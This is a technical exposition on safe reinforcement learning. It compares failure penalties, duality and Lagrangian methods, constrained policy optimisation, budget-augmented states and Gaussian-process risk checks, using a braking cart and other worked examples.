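| about 3,600 | 0.80 m | 0.13% |
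| about 190,000 | 1.00 m | 0.003% |
| about 16 billion | 2.00 m | 1 in a billion |

The risk is above zero in every row, and in the last one the cart stops about 1.5 m from a wall it was supposed to approach closely. With a penalty of a billion points, a policy that lowers the risk by one in a million gains 1,000 points, which outweighs any smaller loss of reward. In effect, the learner minimises risk and uses the reward only to choose between policies that are almost equally safe.

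Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, make this precise for tasks in which every episode ends in either a goal state or an unsafe state. If the reward on entering an unsafe state is below a certain value, the optimal policy minimises the probability of failure whatever the other rewards are. The value is:

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends. C, a measure of the learner's control, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. It equals 1 in a system without noise and approaches 0 as chance has more effect on the outcome. With rewards between −1 and 0, a D of 20 and a C of 0.1, the reward for the unsafe state must be below −200, or below −2,000 if C is 0.01.

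One of their examples shows why a small penalty may not keep a learner safe. The learner loses a point for every step, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only 1, the best policy is to enter it, because that ends the episode sooner. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the best policy is to go to the goal.

A policy is "safe" in this theorem if no other policy has a lower probability of failure. The best available policy counts as safe even if it fails in 20 per cent of runs. Designers can therefore use the theorem to get the lowest possible risk, but that risk may still be above zero or above a stated limit.

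Large penalties also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties of up to 5 in a small grid world with a lava square, where a random action replaced the learner's choice a quarter of the time. The learner took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was large. One reason is that the average loss from a rare crash is hard to estimate from a limited number of runs. When the cart brakes from 1 m with a crash penalty of 190,000, it loses an average of about 6 points per run to crashes. In 1,000 trial runs there is a 97 per cent chance of no crash, and the learner then estimates this loss as zero. If one crash occurs, the estimate jumps to 190 points.

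### When a finite penalty is enough

Without noise, a finite penalty can have the same effect as an infinite one. Massiani and colleagues prove this for systems with bounded rewards in which failure ends the run. They also assume that a system outside the viability kernel fails within a fixed number of steps, T, whatever the controller does. Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold p*. With any penalty above p*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Penalties far above p* give the same optimal policies, so in theory designers cannot set the penalty too high.

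The proof compares the best that can happen outside the kernel with the worst that can happen inside it. Outside, the system collects at most R_out per step, the highest reward available there, and then fails by step T at the latest. Discounting shrinks the penalty p by a factor of γ^T at most, so:

value outside ≤ R_out · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) − p · γ^T

Inside, let V_in be the lowest value of any viable state when the system follows the best safe policy. The step that leaves the kernel may itself earn a tempting reward, so let ΔR be the highest reward of any action that ends outside the kernel minus the lowest reward of any action that ends inside it. Leaving is always worse than staying if ΔR plus γ times the value outside is less than γ times V_in. Solving for the penalty gives the threshold:

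p* = [ R_out · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + ΔR/γ − V_in ] / γ^T

The division by γ^T matters most, because it makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure. Suppose the cart's brake gives exactly 4 m/s² and each step earns between 0 and 1. Once the cart has left the kernel, it will collide within the half second it would need to stop, even under full braking. With 20 control steps a second, T is 10. If γ is 0.9, then 1/γ^T is 2.9 and a penalty of 23 is enough. With 100 steps a second and the same γ, T is 50, 1/γ^T is about 194, and the sufficient penalty rises to about 2,150. The cart is no more dangerous, but the discount of 0.9 now applies every 0.01 seconds instead of every 0.05, so the learner gives very little weight to a crash half a second away. Raising γ to 0.979 would restore that weight and bring 1/γ^T back to 2.9.

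Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reached a similar threshold independently. Their example is also a braking vehicle, and they point out that a driver needs to look ahead only as far as the time it takes to stop. In their version the failed system stays where it is and loses C points at every later step, and the designers need:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

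Here H is the time limit on failure, and r_min and r_max are the bounds on the reward. For the cart with 100 steps a second, C must exceed 193. A loss of 193 at every step, discounted at 0.9, is worth 1,930 at the moment of failure, close to the 2,150 from the other formula.

The penalty needed depends on the rewards as well as the timing. Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest sufficient penalty for a simplified satellite that must not crash or drift out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 point at the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough, because a satellite that is certain to fail can't earn it. If the satellite earns 1 point whenever it is near the right height, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because some satellites that are certain to fail still collect the reward as they pass through that height. Rewarding the cart for being close to the wall would also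 raise the penalty needed, since a cart that is about to crash is very close to the wall. Subtracting points for high speed and fuel use also raised the satellite's threshold, to 136, because it reduced the reward in some safe states.

Another of their examples is a robot on a shelf that loses a point per second while on the shelf and gains one per second while falling. With the paper's standard settings, a one-second fall requires a penalty of 4.4 for hitting the floor, and a five-second fall requires 295. The designers can avoid the larger penalty by penalising the robot for leaving the shelf instead. This advice is useful when they know where the edge is, but they do not know where the edge of the viability kernel is for a cart with an uncertain brake.

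The time limit T excludes some common models. For example, a motor may be able to right a leaning pole only up to a certain angle. Beyond that angle the pole will fall, but the closer it starts to the limit, the longer it takes to fall, and the fall time has no upper bound. Massiani and colleagues note that continuous-time models with smooth dynamics generally behave this way. They argue that such models are often accurate near normal operation but unrealistic about how long a system can last once failure is unavoidable, and that a designer can change the model to include a time limit. They expect the result to extend to bounded disturbances if the viability kernel is replaced by the set of states that a controller can keep safe under every such disturbance. If no such set exists, as with normally distributed noise, they expect penalties to harm the policy. The proof also assumes exact value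 functions. Neural networks only approximate these, and it is an open question whether a finite penalty is enough for them.

### Risk that no finite penalty removes

Noise can make every finite penalty too small even when a zero-risk action is available. Suppose a machine has a throttle that the learner can set to any value a between 0 and 1. The reward is a, and the probability of failure is a². The setting a = 0 is perfectly safe. With a penalty M of at least a half, the learner maximises:

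a − M·a²

The maximum is at a = 1/(2M), where the risk is 1/(4M²). A penalty of 5 gives a throttle setting of 0.1 and a risk of 1 per cent, and a penalty of 50 gives a setting of 0.01 and a risk of 0.01 per cent. The risk falls quickly as the penalty grows, but only an infinite cost brings the throttle to zero.

No finite penalty makes zero the best throttle setting, because near zero the reward grows much faster than the risk. At a = 0.001 the machine gains a thousandth of a point for a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and only a penalty above 1,000 makes that worse than leaving the throttle at zero. At a = 0.0001 the penalty has to exceed 10,000, and the required penalty grows without limit as a approaches zero. If the risk were a/100 instead of a², any penalty above 100 would make zero the best setting. The formula from Nangue Tasse and colleagues also gives an infinite penalty for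 the a² machine, because two throttle settings can have failure probabilities arbitrarily close together, which makes C zero.

On this machine, a finite penalty can enforce any limit on the probability of failure except a limit of zero. A limit of δ allows throttle settings up to √δ, and a penalty of 1/(2√δ) makes √δ the optimal setting.

### Tolerances that no penalty can express

On other machines, a tolerance for some risk is harder to express than the ban. Suppose the learner chooses once among three actions, and the designers accept a 5 per cent risk of failure. The cautious action earns 0 with no risk, the moderate action earns 4 with a 5 per cent risk, and the bold action earns 10 with a 10 per cent risk. The moderate action is the best within the limit. The table gives each action's score, which is its reward minus the penalty times the risk.

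| Penalty | Cautious | Moderate | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 150 | 0 | −3.5 | −5 |

The moderate action beats the cautious one only if the penalty is below 80, and it beats the bold one only if the penalty is above 120, so no penalty makes the learner prefer it to both. As the penalty rises past 100, the learner switches from the bold action, which carries twice the accepted risk, to the cautious one, which earns nothing.

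On a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, a straight line from the cautious action to the bold one passes through a reward of 5 at a risk of 5 per cent. The moderate action earns 4 and lies below the line, which is why no fixed penalty can make it the best choice. If it earned 6, it would lie above the line, and any penalty between 80 and 120 would do so. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the general rule that fixed penalties can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope, the outer boundary formed by such lines. In their example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, a penalty coefficient below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and one above 1 leads to x = 0, which uses none of the permitted leeway. Engineers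 usually cannot check in advance whether their problem has trade-offs that fixed penalties cannot reach, because that requires knowing the trade-off curve near the limit.

Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, found the same jump in a planning problem. They let the accepted risk depend on the expected reward, since the operators of an underwater probe might take it closer to rocks for a more valuable sample. In their example, the accepted probability of failure is 0.004 times the expected reward, so a plan worth 10 points is allowed a 4 per cent chance of failure. Of three actions, the third exceeds its limit, and the second is the better of the two within their limits. However, the second action is not optimal under any penalty. The third is optimal when the penalty is below 125, the first is optimal when it is above 125, and the two tie at 125.

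The difficulty can persist even in longer tasks, where the learner has many actions to combine. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a constrained task in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy.

### Strong duality and the coin toss

A learner that may choose at random can do better than the moderate action. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the cautious and the bold action, it earns 5 on average and fails with a probability of 5 per cent. The coin toss meets the limit and earns one point more than the best single action that does, so a team that allows random policies would never want the moderate action. This is the main reply to the counterexamples above, and it connects them to the theory of *duality*, the usual mathematical justification for penalties.

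The theory treats the penalty as a price λ on risk. For each price, it considers the highest value of the following expression over all policies:

reward − λ · (risk − δ)

This value is never below the best reward attainable within the limit δ, because the second term adds zero or more to the reward of any policy that respects the limit. The lowest such value over all penalties λ is the *dual* value. *Strong duality* means that the dual value equals the best attainable reward. In the three-action example with δ at 5 per cent, the dual value is 5, reached at λ = 100. The coin toss also earns 5, so strong duality holds for random policies. For single actions the best attainable reward is 4, which leaves a *duality gap* of 1.

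Strong duality guarantees that, at the right penalty λ, the best policy that respects the limit is among the highest-scoring policies, but not that maximising the score will produce it. At λ = 100, the cautious action, the bold action and every random mixture of the two have the same score. An ordinary learning algorithm may return any of them, including mixtures that break the limit by choosing the bold action more than half the time.

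Massiani and colleagues construct an even starker case. A machine can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a failure state for a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.1. If it jumps with probability θ, its discounted reward and its discounted risk are both 0.1·θ. With a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, the best policy jumps with a probability of 10 per cent. With a penalty p on failure, the score is:

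0.1 · θ · (1 − 0.1·p)

The learner always jumps if the penalty is below 10 and never jumps if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the bracket is zero and every θ gets the same score, so a policy that always destroys the machine scores as well as the correct one. This happens even though strong duality holds and 10 is the optimal penalty.

Massiani and colleagues explain why such ties are unavoidable. In an ordinary decision problem, a random choice is optimal only if the actions it mixes are equally good, so the only penalty that permits the right mixture is one that makes the learner indifferent between safety and failure. A ban on all risk avoids this problem because it confines the system to the viability kernel, where the learner faces an ordinary problem with a deterministic solution. They conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable for tasks that allow a non-zero risk.

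Planners have a partial remedy. Ono, Pavone and colleagues' planner for Mars landings limits the sum of the per-step risks and searches for the penalty at which the risk crosses that limit. The risk never increases as the penalty rises, so a root-finding method can narrow the range between a penalty that is too low and one that is high enough, typically in 10 to 30 rounds. Using the policy for the higher penalty keeps the risk within the limit. In their simulations the loss of performance was small. In the three-action example, the same procedure would choose the cautious action and give up all the reward, so its usefulness depends on how large the jump between policies is in a particular task.

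Ayton and Williams prefer deterministic policies because engineers can interpret and repeat them more easily. They also cite arguments that random policies are hard to execute reliably, especially when several machines must coordinate. But computers can find the best random policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while no comparably fast method is known for finding the best deterministic one. Whether a coin toss is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the risk limit. The risk is 5 per cent before the coin lands, but afterwards half of the runs go ahead with a 10 per cent risk. The operators of an irreplaceable machine may not want to start a run knowing that, while a fleet operator who cares about total losses has less reason to object.

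### An infinite penalty on the probability itself

The infinite cost at the start of this section applied to failure itself. Designers could instead apply it to the policy's probability of failure, so that the penalty is zero when that probability is at most ε and infinite when it is higher. Wang and Gros prove that this penalty is equivalent to a chance constraint over the whole mission. It works with normally distributed noise, and in the three-action example it excludes the bold action and leaves the moderate one as the best single choice.

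However, standard algorithms cannot use it. *Dynamic programming*, the method behind most planning and much of reinforcement learning, works backwards from the end of an episode and finds the best action for each state from the average value of the states that may follow. The penalty for a whole mission must therefore equal the average of the penalties for its possible branches. Suppose a mission splits at random into two equally likely branches, one with no risk and one with a risk of 20 per cent, and ε is 10 per cent. The whole mission has a risk of exactly 10 per cent and incurs no penalty. But if the planner assesses each branch separately, the second incurs an infinite penalty, which makes the average infinite. Wang and Gros show that penalties proportional to the probability of failure, plus or minus a constant, avoid this problem, and they suspect that no others do. But a proportional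 penalty is equivalent to a fixed penalty on failure, so it has all the limitations described above.

Their solution is to add a function to the state, alongside the system's current position. For every possible position, this function gives the probability density of being there without having failed so far. Dynamic programming then gives the exact answer. The drawback is that one component of the state is now an entire function instead of a few numbers, and they work through the method only for a one-dimensional system with two steps.

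### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

A limit on the accumulated cost of each run needs a much smaller addition. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add a single number to the state, the part of the safety budget that remains. The name stands for "safety augmented". If a run may accumulate a cost of at most ξ, the remaining budget z starts at ξ and falls with each cost:

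z_0 = ξ, and z_(h+1) = z_h − c(s_h, a_h)

Their general version also discounts the costs, but their experiments did not. The learner receives its normal reward while the budget z is at or above zero, and a reward of minus infinity at every step once z is negative. Costs are never negative, so z stays negative once it falls below zero, and a run that ends with z at or above zero has respected the limit throughout.

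The best action depends on the extra number, the remaining budget. Suppose two carts are at the same distance from a padded wall and moving at the same speed, but one has a budget of 5 left and the other has 0.5. If a light touch uses 1 unit, only the first cart can touch the wall without exceeding its budget. A policy that doesn't take the budget as an input has to treat the two carts alike. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state in a double pendulum task, the learner became cautious and left much of its budget unused, and its performance dropped considerably. Removing it did little harm in a simpler pendulum task, because all runs started in nearly the same position and used up their budgets at nearly the same rate.

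Sootla and colleagues prove that if the problem with the infinite cost has an optimal policy with a finite score, that policy is also the best of those that respect the limit with probability 1. The result doesn't apply if noise gives every policy some chance of exceeding the budget, because every policy then scores minus infinity, as the options did in the cart example.

Computers cannot learn from infinite rewards, so in practice a finite cost n per step replaces the infinite one. The team proves that the optimal values approach those of the infinite problem as n grows. For the double pendulum they used n = 200, where the normal reward per step was at most about 1. They also tried values from 0 to 100,000 with a budget of 40:

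| n | Average task score (higher is better) | Cost that 95% of runs stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 39.5 |

A moderate n worked best in this test, although in theory n should be as large as possible. In 95 per cent of runs, n hardly affected safety. In the rest, raising n to 100 reduced the number of violations, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute their return to numerical problems from mixing very large costs with rewards of about 1.

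Their results show a clear advantage over limiting the average cost. In a simulated task with a small robot and a cost budget of 20, a method that limited the expected cost averaged 19.2, but a tenth of its runs had a cost of 52 or more. The version with the budget in the state averaged 0.19, and at least 99 per cent of its runs had no cost, though its task score was lower, at 2.77 against 2.96. A few runs still broke the limit. In an easier pendulum task, the team saw no violations in 500 runs and described the policies as safe with probability 1. Even if all the runs had used one policy, that result would be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

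Because the budget is an input to the policy, operators can change it after training, whereas changing a penalty generally requires new training. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and these policies worked well when tested on particular budgets such as 40 and 80. Each additional constraint would add a number to the state, which makes learning slower, and the team did not test more than one constraint. They also state that the method does not prevent violations during training.

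### What penalties do well

Penalties remain common despite these limitations, and for good reasons. Ramirez and colleagues argue against using penalties for strict requirements, but grant that penalties give a single objective that standard training software can handle, need almost no assumptions about the problem and add little computation. They also consider penalties appropriate for preferences that designers are willing to trade against performance. If a crash only breaks a bumper that costs 50 points to replace, a penalty of 50 is the true cost, and a limit on the probability of a crash would restrict behavior needlessly.

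A penalty also requires no estimate of the failure probability. The learner only has to detect a failure and subtract the points. By contrast, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a cart crashes in fewer than 1 per cent of runs takes about 300 runs without a crash. Massiani and colleagues add that, on real machines, engineers frequently use controllers trained with penalties. They cite a 2019 benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods met the constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems.

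A finite penalty avoids the work of computing the probability of a violation only until someone needs to know how safe the policy is. Ono, Williams and Blackmore point out that a large penalty does not guarantee any bound on that probability, and Ayton and Williams note that confirming a bound requires computing the probability. If the risk turns out to be too high, the team has to choose another penalty and train again. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network task that took seven complete training runs to find a coefficient that met the requirement closely. In software this wastes computing time, but on a physical cart each run could end in a crash. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that a team can relax a safety requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning, whereas everyone can see when a stated limit is raised from 1 per cent to 2.

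The most serious weakness of penalties for safe exploration is that they affect the learner's choices only after it has experienced a failure or can predict one. A model-free learner on the real cart, for example, learns about the penalty by hitting the wall. Thomas and colleagues observe that model-free algorithms typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them, so their own method applies the penalty to runs simulated with a learned dynamics model.

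## Adjusting penalties during learning and checking each policy before it runs

Some algorithms adjust the penalty while they learn, using the costs they observe, instead of relying on one chosen by hand. Others use a learned dynamics model to estimate the risk of each new policy, so that they can block a dangerous policy before it runs on the machine.

### A penalty that follows the observed cost

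A *Lagrangian method* learns the penalty along with the policy. Let J_R(π) and J_C(π) be the expected total reward and cost of a policy π, d the cost budget, and λ the penalty per unit of cost. The method repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy π_k for a batch of episodes and estimate its reward and cost.
2. Change the policy slightly, in the direction that increases J_R(π) − λ_k · J_C(π).
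3. Update the penalty: λ_(k+1) = max(0, λ_k + α · (J_C(π_k) − d))

The learning rate α sets how fast the penalty changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises when the cost exceeds the budget and can fall when the policy is safely below it. In terms of duality, the method searches for the optimal penalty on risk while it trains the policy.

In the earlier example with three actions, the bold action has a 10 per cent risk and scores the same as the cautious one when the penalty λ is 100. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, α is 100, λ starts at zero, and the learner always picks the action with the highest score. It picks the bold action, exceeds the limit by 5 percentage points, and raises λ by 5. Reaching 100 takes 20 such updates, and if each update uses 50 runs, about 100 of the 1,000 runs fail. From then on, λ keeps crossing 100, and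 the learner switches between the bold and cautious actions. Its average risk settles at 5 per cent, as intended, but about half of its runs carry a risk of 10 per cent.

A larger α shortens the dangerous early phase. With α at 1,000, two updates are enough to end it, but chance then affects λ more. One extra failure in a batch of 50 raises the estimated risk by 2 percentage points and λ by 20.

Designers can also start with a high penalty and let it fall. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried this with an initial value of 1,000 on a simple simulated robot. The high penalty kept the robot within its limit but could reduce the reward substantially. They add that starting high is not enough in general, because the penalty may have fallen by the time the learner picks up a new, riskier skill. In one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot roughly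 respected its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. The penalty then could not rise fast enough to keep the robot within its limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why the cost tends to swing around the limit. The penalty is a running sum of past violations, so it grows while the cost is above the limit. It is largest just as the cost falls back to the limit, and so it keeps pushing the cost lower. The penalty shrinks only while the cost is under the limit, so it is smallest when the cost rises past the limit again. Together, the equations for the policy and the penalty describe a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. They also note that the proofs of convergence rely on changing the penalty more slowly than the policy, which implies that many unsafe policies may run before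 the penalty takes full effect.

Their remedy comes from control engineering, where a *PID controller* combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. If e_k is the amount by which the cost of policy k exceeds the budget, the penalty becomes:

λ_k = max(0, K_P · e_k + K_I · Σ e_j + K_D · (e_k − e_(k−1)))

The sum runs over all policies so far, and each constant K sets the strength of one term. The ordinary Lagrangian method has only the middle term. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and adds damping, and the derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, this method greatly reduced the swings and the violations. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term can make learning unstable. All three terms also depend on costs from policies that have already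 run, so a policy that suddenly becomes unsafe will still run on the machine.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues tried to keep every policy close to the limit throughout training. Their algorithm, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), calculates a new penalty for each update rather than carrying over the previous one. It bases the penalty on an estimate of how the proposed change would affect the cost.

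The estimate uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more reward or cost it brings than the current policy would bring on average from the same state. Let A_R and A_C be the advantages for reward and cost, and let D measure how differently two policies choose their actions, averaged over states. Each update solves this problem:

maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ κ

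The states come from runs of the old policy π_k, and the actions come from the new policy π. The second constraint defines a *trust region*, a set of policies similar enough to the old one for the estimate to be useful. The cart example needs this constraint because runs that begin braking at 1 m provide no data about full speed at 0.6 m, so they are of little use for evaluating a policy that starts braking there.

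The exact problem is too hard to solve for neural networks, so CPO approximates it. It replaces the reward and cost with linear estimates and the trust region with a quadratic one, solves the simpler problem, and shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. The step can still produce a policy that exceeds the budget. If no policy in the trust region then appears to stay within the budget, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to lower the cost.

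Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a new policy can exceed the budget when the estimates are exact:

J_C(π_(k+1)) ≤ d + √(2κ) · γ · a / (1 − γ)²

Here a is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound very loose for long tasks. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.01, the possible excess is 1,400 times a. If the cost is the cart's probability of crashing, which cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless a is below about 0.0007. The proof also covers a stricter update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, but Achiam and colleagues rejected it because its steps would be impractically small.

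"Constrained Policy Optimization" reports tests of its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots, including a four-legged one and a humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO held the cost near the limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it in the simpler tasks, while a Lagrangian method often overshot the limit or overcorrected. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. With the four-legged robot, a coefficient of 1 led to huge costs, and with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

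"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) also trained a network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that probability to the cost. The stricter cost gave CPO a safety margin that made up for nearly all of its approximation errors in these tests. Unlike a check in a model, the prediction only affected learning and did not stop any policy from running.

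### Counting violations during training

Comparing safe exploration methods requires a measure that covers all of training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with separate signals for reward and cost. In its 18 constrained tasks, one of three robots must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The layout changes in every episode so that the robot cannot memorise a safe path.

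Ray and colleagues mainly measure safety during training by the *cost rate*, the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. If an average episode has T steps, training stayed within the budget d on average when the cost rate times T was at most d. They concede that a learner whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as one whose cost is steady.

The next table gives their averages over all 18 tasks, as multiples of the values for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. TRPO, another standard algorithm, uses a trust region.

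| Algorithm | Reward of final policy | Excess cost of final policy | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

By the end of training, the Lagrangian methods were almost within the limit, but their cost rate over the whole of training was still about a quarter of the unconstrained learner's. CPO violated the limit far more than they did, which surprised Ray and colleagues because CPO had done better in the 2017 tests.

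According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024), CPO tends to overshoot the cost limit and swing back because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint affects its updates only when the policy is already near the limit. The paper's algorithm, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance that defines the trust region. A policy at the limit counts as infinitely far from a safe one, so updates start to turn away before they reach the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO works only on reducing cost until the cost falls below 80 per cent of the limit, then resumes learning the task.

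They compared ten algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym, and measured *cost regret*, the sum of the expected excess costs over all updates:

Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

Cost regret counts only costs above the budget, whereas Ray and colleagues deliberately counted every cost because equal costs usually mean equal harm. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty was safe at the end of training but had much higher regret than the other algorithms that ended safely. C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the leading algorithms with notably lower regret. P3O had even lower regret, but it stayed well below the budget and earned less reward.

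Milosevic and colleagues point out that an exact version of C-TRPO would never violate the constraint if it started from a safe policy. But that version would need the expected cost of each proposed policy, which is unavailable before the policy runs. These methods have to estimate it from runs of the old policy, and the estimation errors can take the learner over the limit.

In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) address the early part of training, when the learner knows least about costs. Their algorithm moves the policy toward the safe set in small steps instead of forcing it there at once. Each round finds an improved target policy that is closer to the safe set, then trains a neural network to imitate it. They report more stable learning, particularly early on, and results that match or exceed those of carefully tuned competing algorithms. They prove that the policies converge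 to the safe set, but policies along the way may still lie outside it.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, work on *off-policy* methods, which reuse data from earlier policies and therefore need fewer runs. Such a method can collect data with a more adventurous policy than the one it is training, and nothing in the usual designs limits the cost of that exploration. Their algorithm, COX-Q, predicts the total future cost of an action. Where the prediction is within the budget, it explores in the direction of higher reward, and where it is above the budget, it looks for a direction that improves both reward and cost. If the predicted cost is q and rises by s for each unit of exploration, the permitted amount is at most:

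(d − q) / s

If the prediction is already over the budget and s is positive, COX-Q does not move in that direction. To avoid underestimating the cost, it trains several predictors and, in some tasks, discards their lowest estimates.

Li and colleagues counted collisions and departures from the road while a simulated car learned to drive. The car trained for 512,000 steps in each scenario, and they excluded the first 5,120 from the count. The table compares COX-Q with a PID Lagrangian method and CAL, an earlier off-policy method that uses cautious cost estimates.

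| Scenario and measure | PID Lagrangian | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,544 | 1,665 |
| Overtaking: collisions in 2,000 test runs | 331 | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection: unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 739 | 1,123 |
| Intersection: collisions in 2,000 test runs | 183 | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction: unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,675 | 1,794 |
| T-junction: collisions in 2,000 test runs | 195 | 36 | 21 |

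COX-Q's final policies had about half as many collisions as CAL's, but CAL was safer during training, with fewer unsafe events in all three scenarios. The comparison is only suggestive, because each method trained once per scenario. The budget was also so close to zero that every policy exceeded it during training, so Li and colleagues switched off one of COX-Q's controls on exploration.

Even the best count in the table, 739, would be unacceptable for a real car. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q does not control the cost effectively early in training, when too little data makes the cost predictions unreliable. They suggest combining it with a learned dynamics model. *SB-TRPO* likewise says that model-free methods often either fail to get violations close to zero or become too conservative to do the task well.

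### Predicting the risk of a policy that has never run

In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) use a learned dynamics model to decide whether a policy may run. Their method, SafePen, extends PILCO, Deisenroth and Rasmussen's 2011 algorithm for learning control from very little data. PILCO learns a Gaussian process model of the system, improves the policy inside the model, runs the improved policy once on the real system, and adds the new data to the model.

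The GP predicts the change in the state from one step to the next, Δx, given the present state and action. There is a separate GP for each state variable. All use the *squared exponential* kernel, which for two inputs z and z′ is:

k(z, z′) = σ_s² · exp(−½ · Σ (z_i − z′_i)² / ℓ_i²)

Each length scale ℓ_i sets how far input i has to move before the output changes substantially, and σ_s² sets the overall size of the variation. Two inputs that differ by one length scale in a single variable have a correlation of 0.61, which drops to 0.01 at three length scales. The learner fits these numbers and the noise level to the data. For the cart, a long length scale for speed would let the learner use stops at 1 m/s to make predictions at 2 m/s, while a short one would leave those predictions very uncertain.

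The uncertainty at each step of an episode feeds into the next. SafePen handles this by applying *moment matching* at every step.

1. It describes the current state by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and works out the distribution of the action the policy would take.
2. It averages the GP's predictions over all these possible states and actions. This gives the exact mean and covariance of the change, including both the uncertainty of the GP and the spread of the inputs.
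3. The true distribution of the change is usually not normal, but SafePen replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance.
4. It adds the change to the state:

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + μ_Δ

Σ_t = Σ_(t−1) + Σ_Δ + C + Cᵀ

C is the covariance between the old state and the change. It matters because errors can reinforce each other. A cart that is farther along than predicted may also be moving faster. If the standard deviation is 3 cm for the cart's position and 2 cm for its next movement, the new position has a standard deviation of 3.6 cm if the two are uncorrelated, but 4.4 cm if their correlation is 0.5.

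The result is a predicted distribution for every step of the episode. Let q_t be the share of the distribution at step t that lies in the set of safe states S. SafePen multiplies these shares to estimate the probability Q that the whole episode is safe:

Q ≈ Π q_t, where q_t = ∫ N(x | μ_t, Σ_t) dx, integrated over S

Suppose the cart is far from the wall for the first 20 steps of an episode, so q_t is almost exactly 1. For the last five steps, the model predicts a gap of 12 cm with a standard deviation of 6 cm, so each q_t is 0.977 and Q is 0.89. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 5 cm, each q_t rises to 0.992 and Q to 0.96. With a risk tolerance of 10 per cent, the policy would fail the check before the extra data and pass it afterwards. Epistemic uncertainty therefore restricts which policies the learner can run, as it should, provided that the estimate of Q is accurate.

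### The check and the safety weight

SafePen looks for a policy that maximises the expected reward R plus a weight ξ times the safety probability:

R + ξQ

A GP gives exact formulas for how μ_t and Σ_t depend on the policy's parameters, so the computer can calculate which small change to those parameters would increase this objective most. It improves the policy this way over many rounds without using the machine. The complete procedure with a risk tolerance δ is as follows.

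1. Run an initial policy, often a random one, and record the data.
2. Fit the GP model.
3. Improve the policy in the model until R + ξQ stops rising or time runs out.
4. Calculate Q. If it is not above 1 − δ, block the policy, multiply ξ by a constant greater than 1, and return to step 3.
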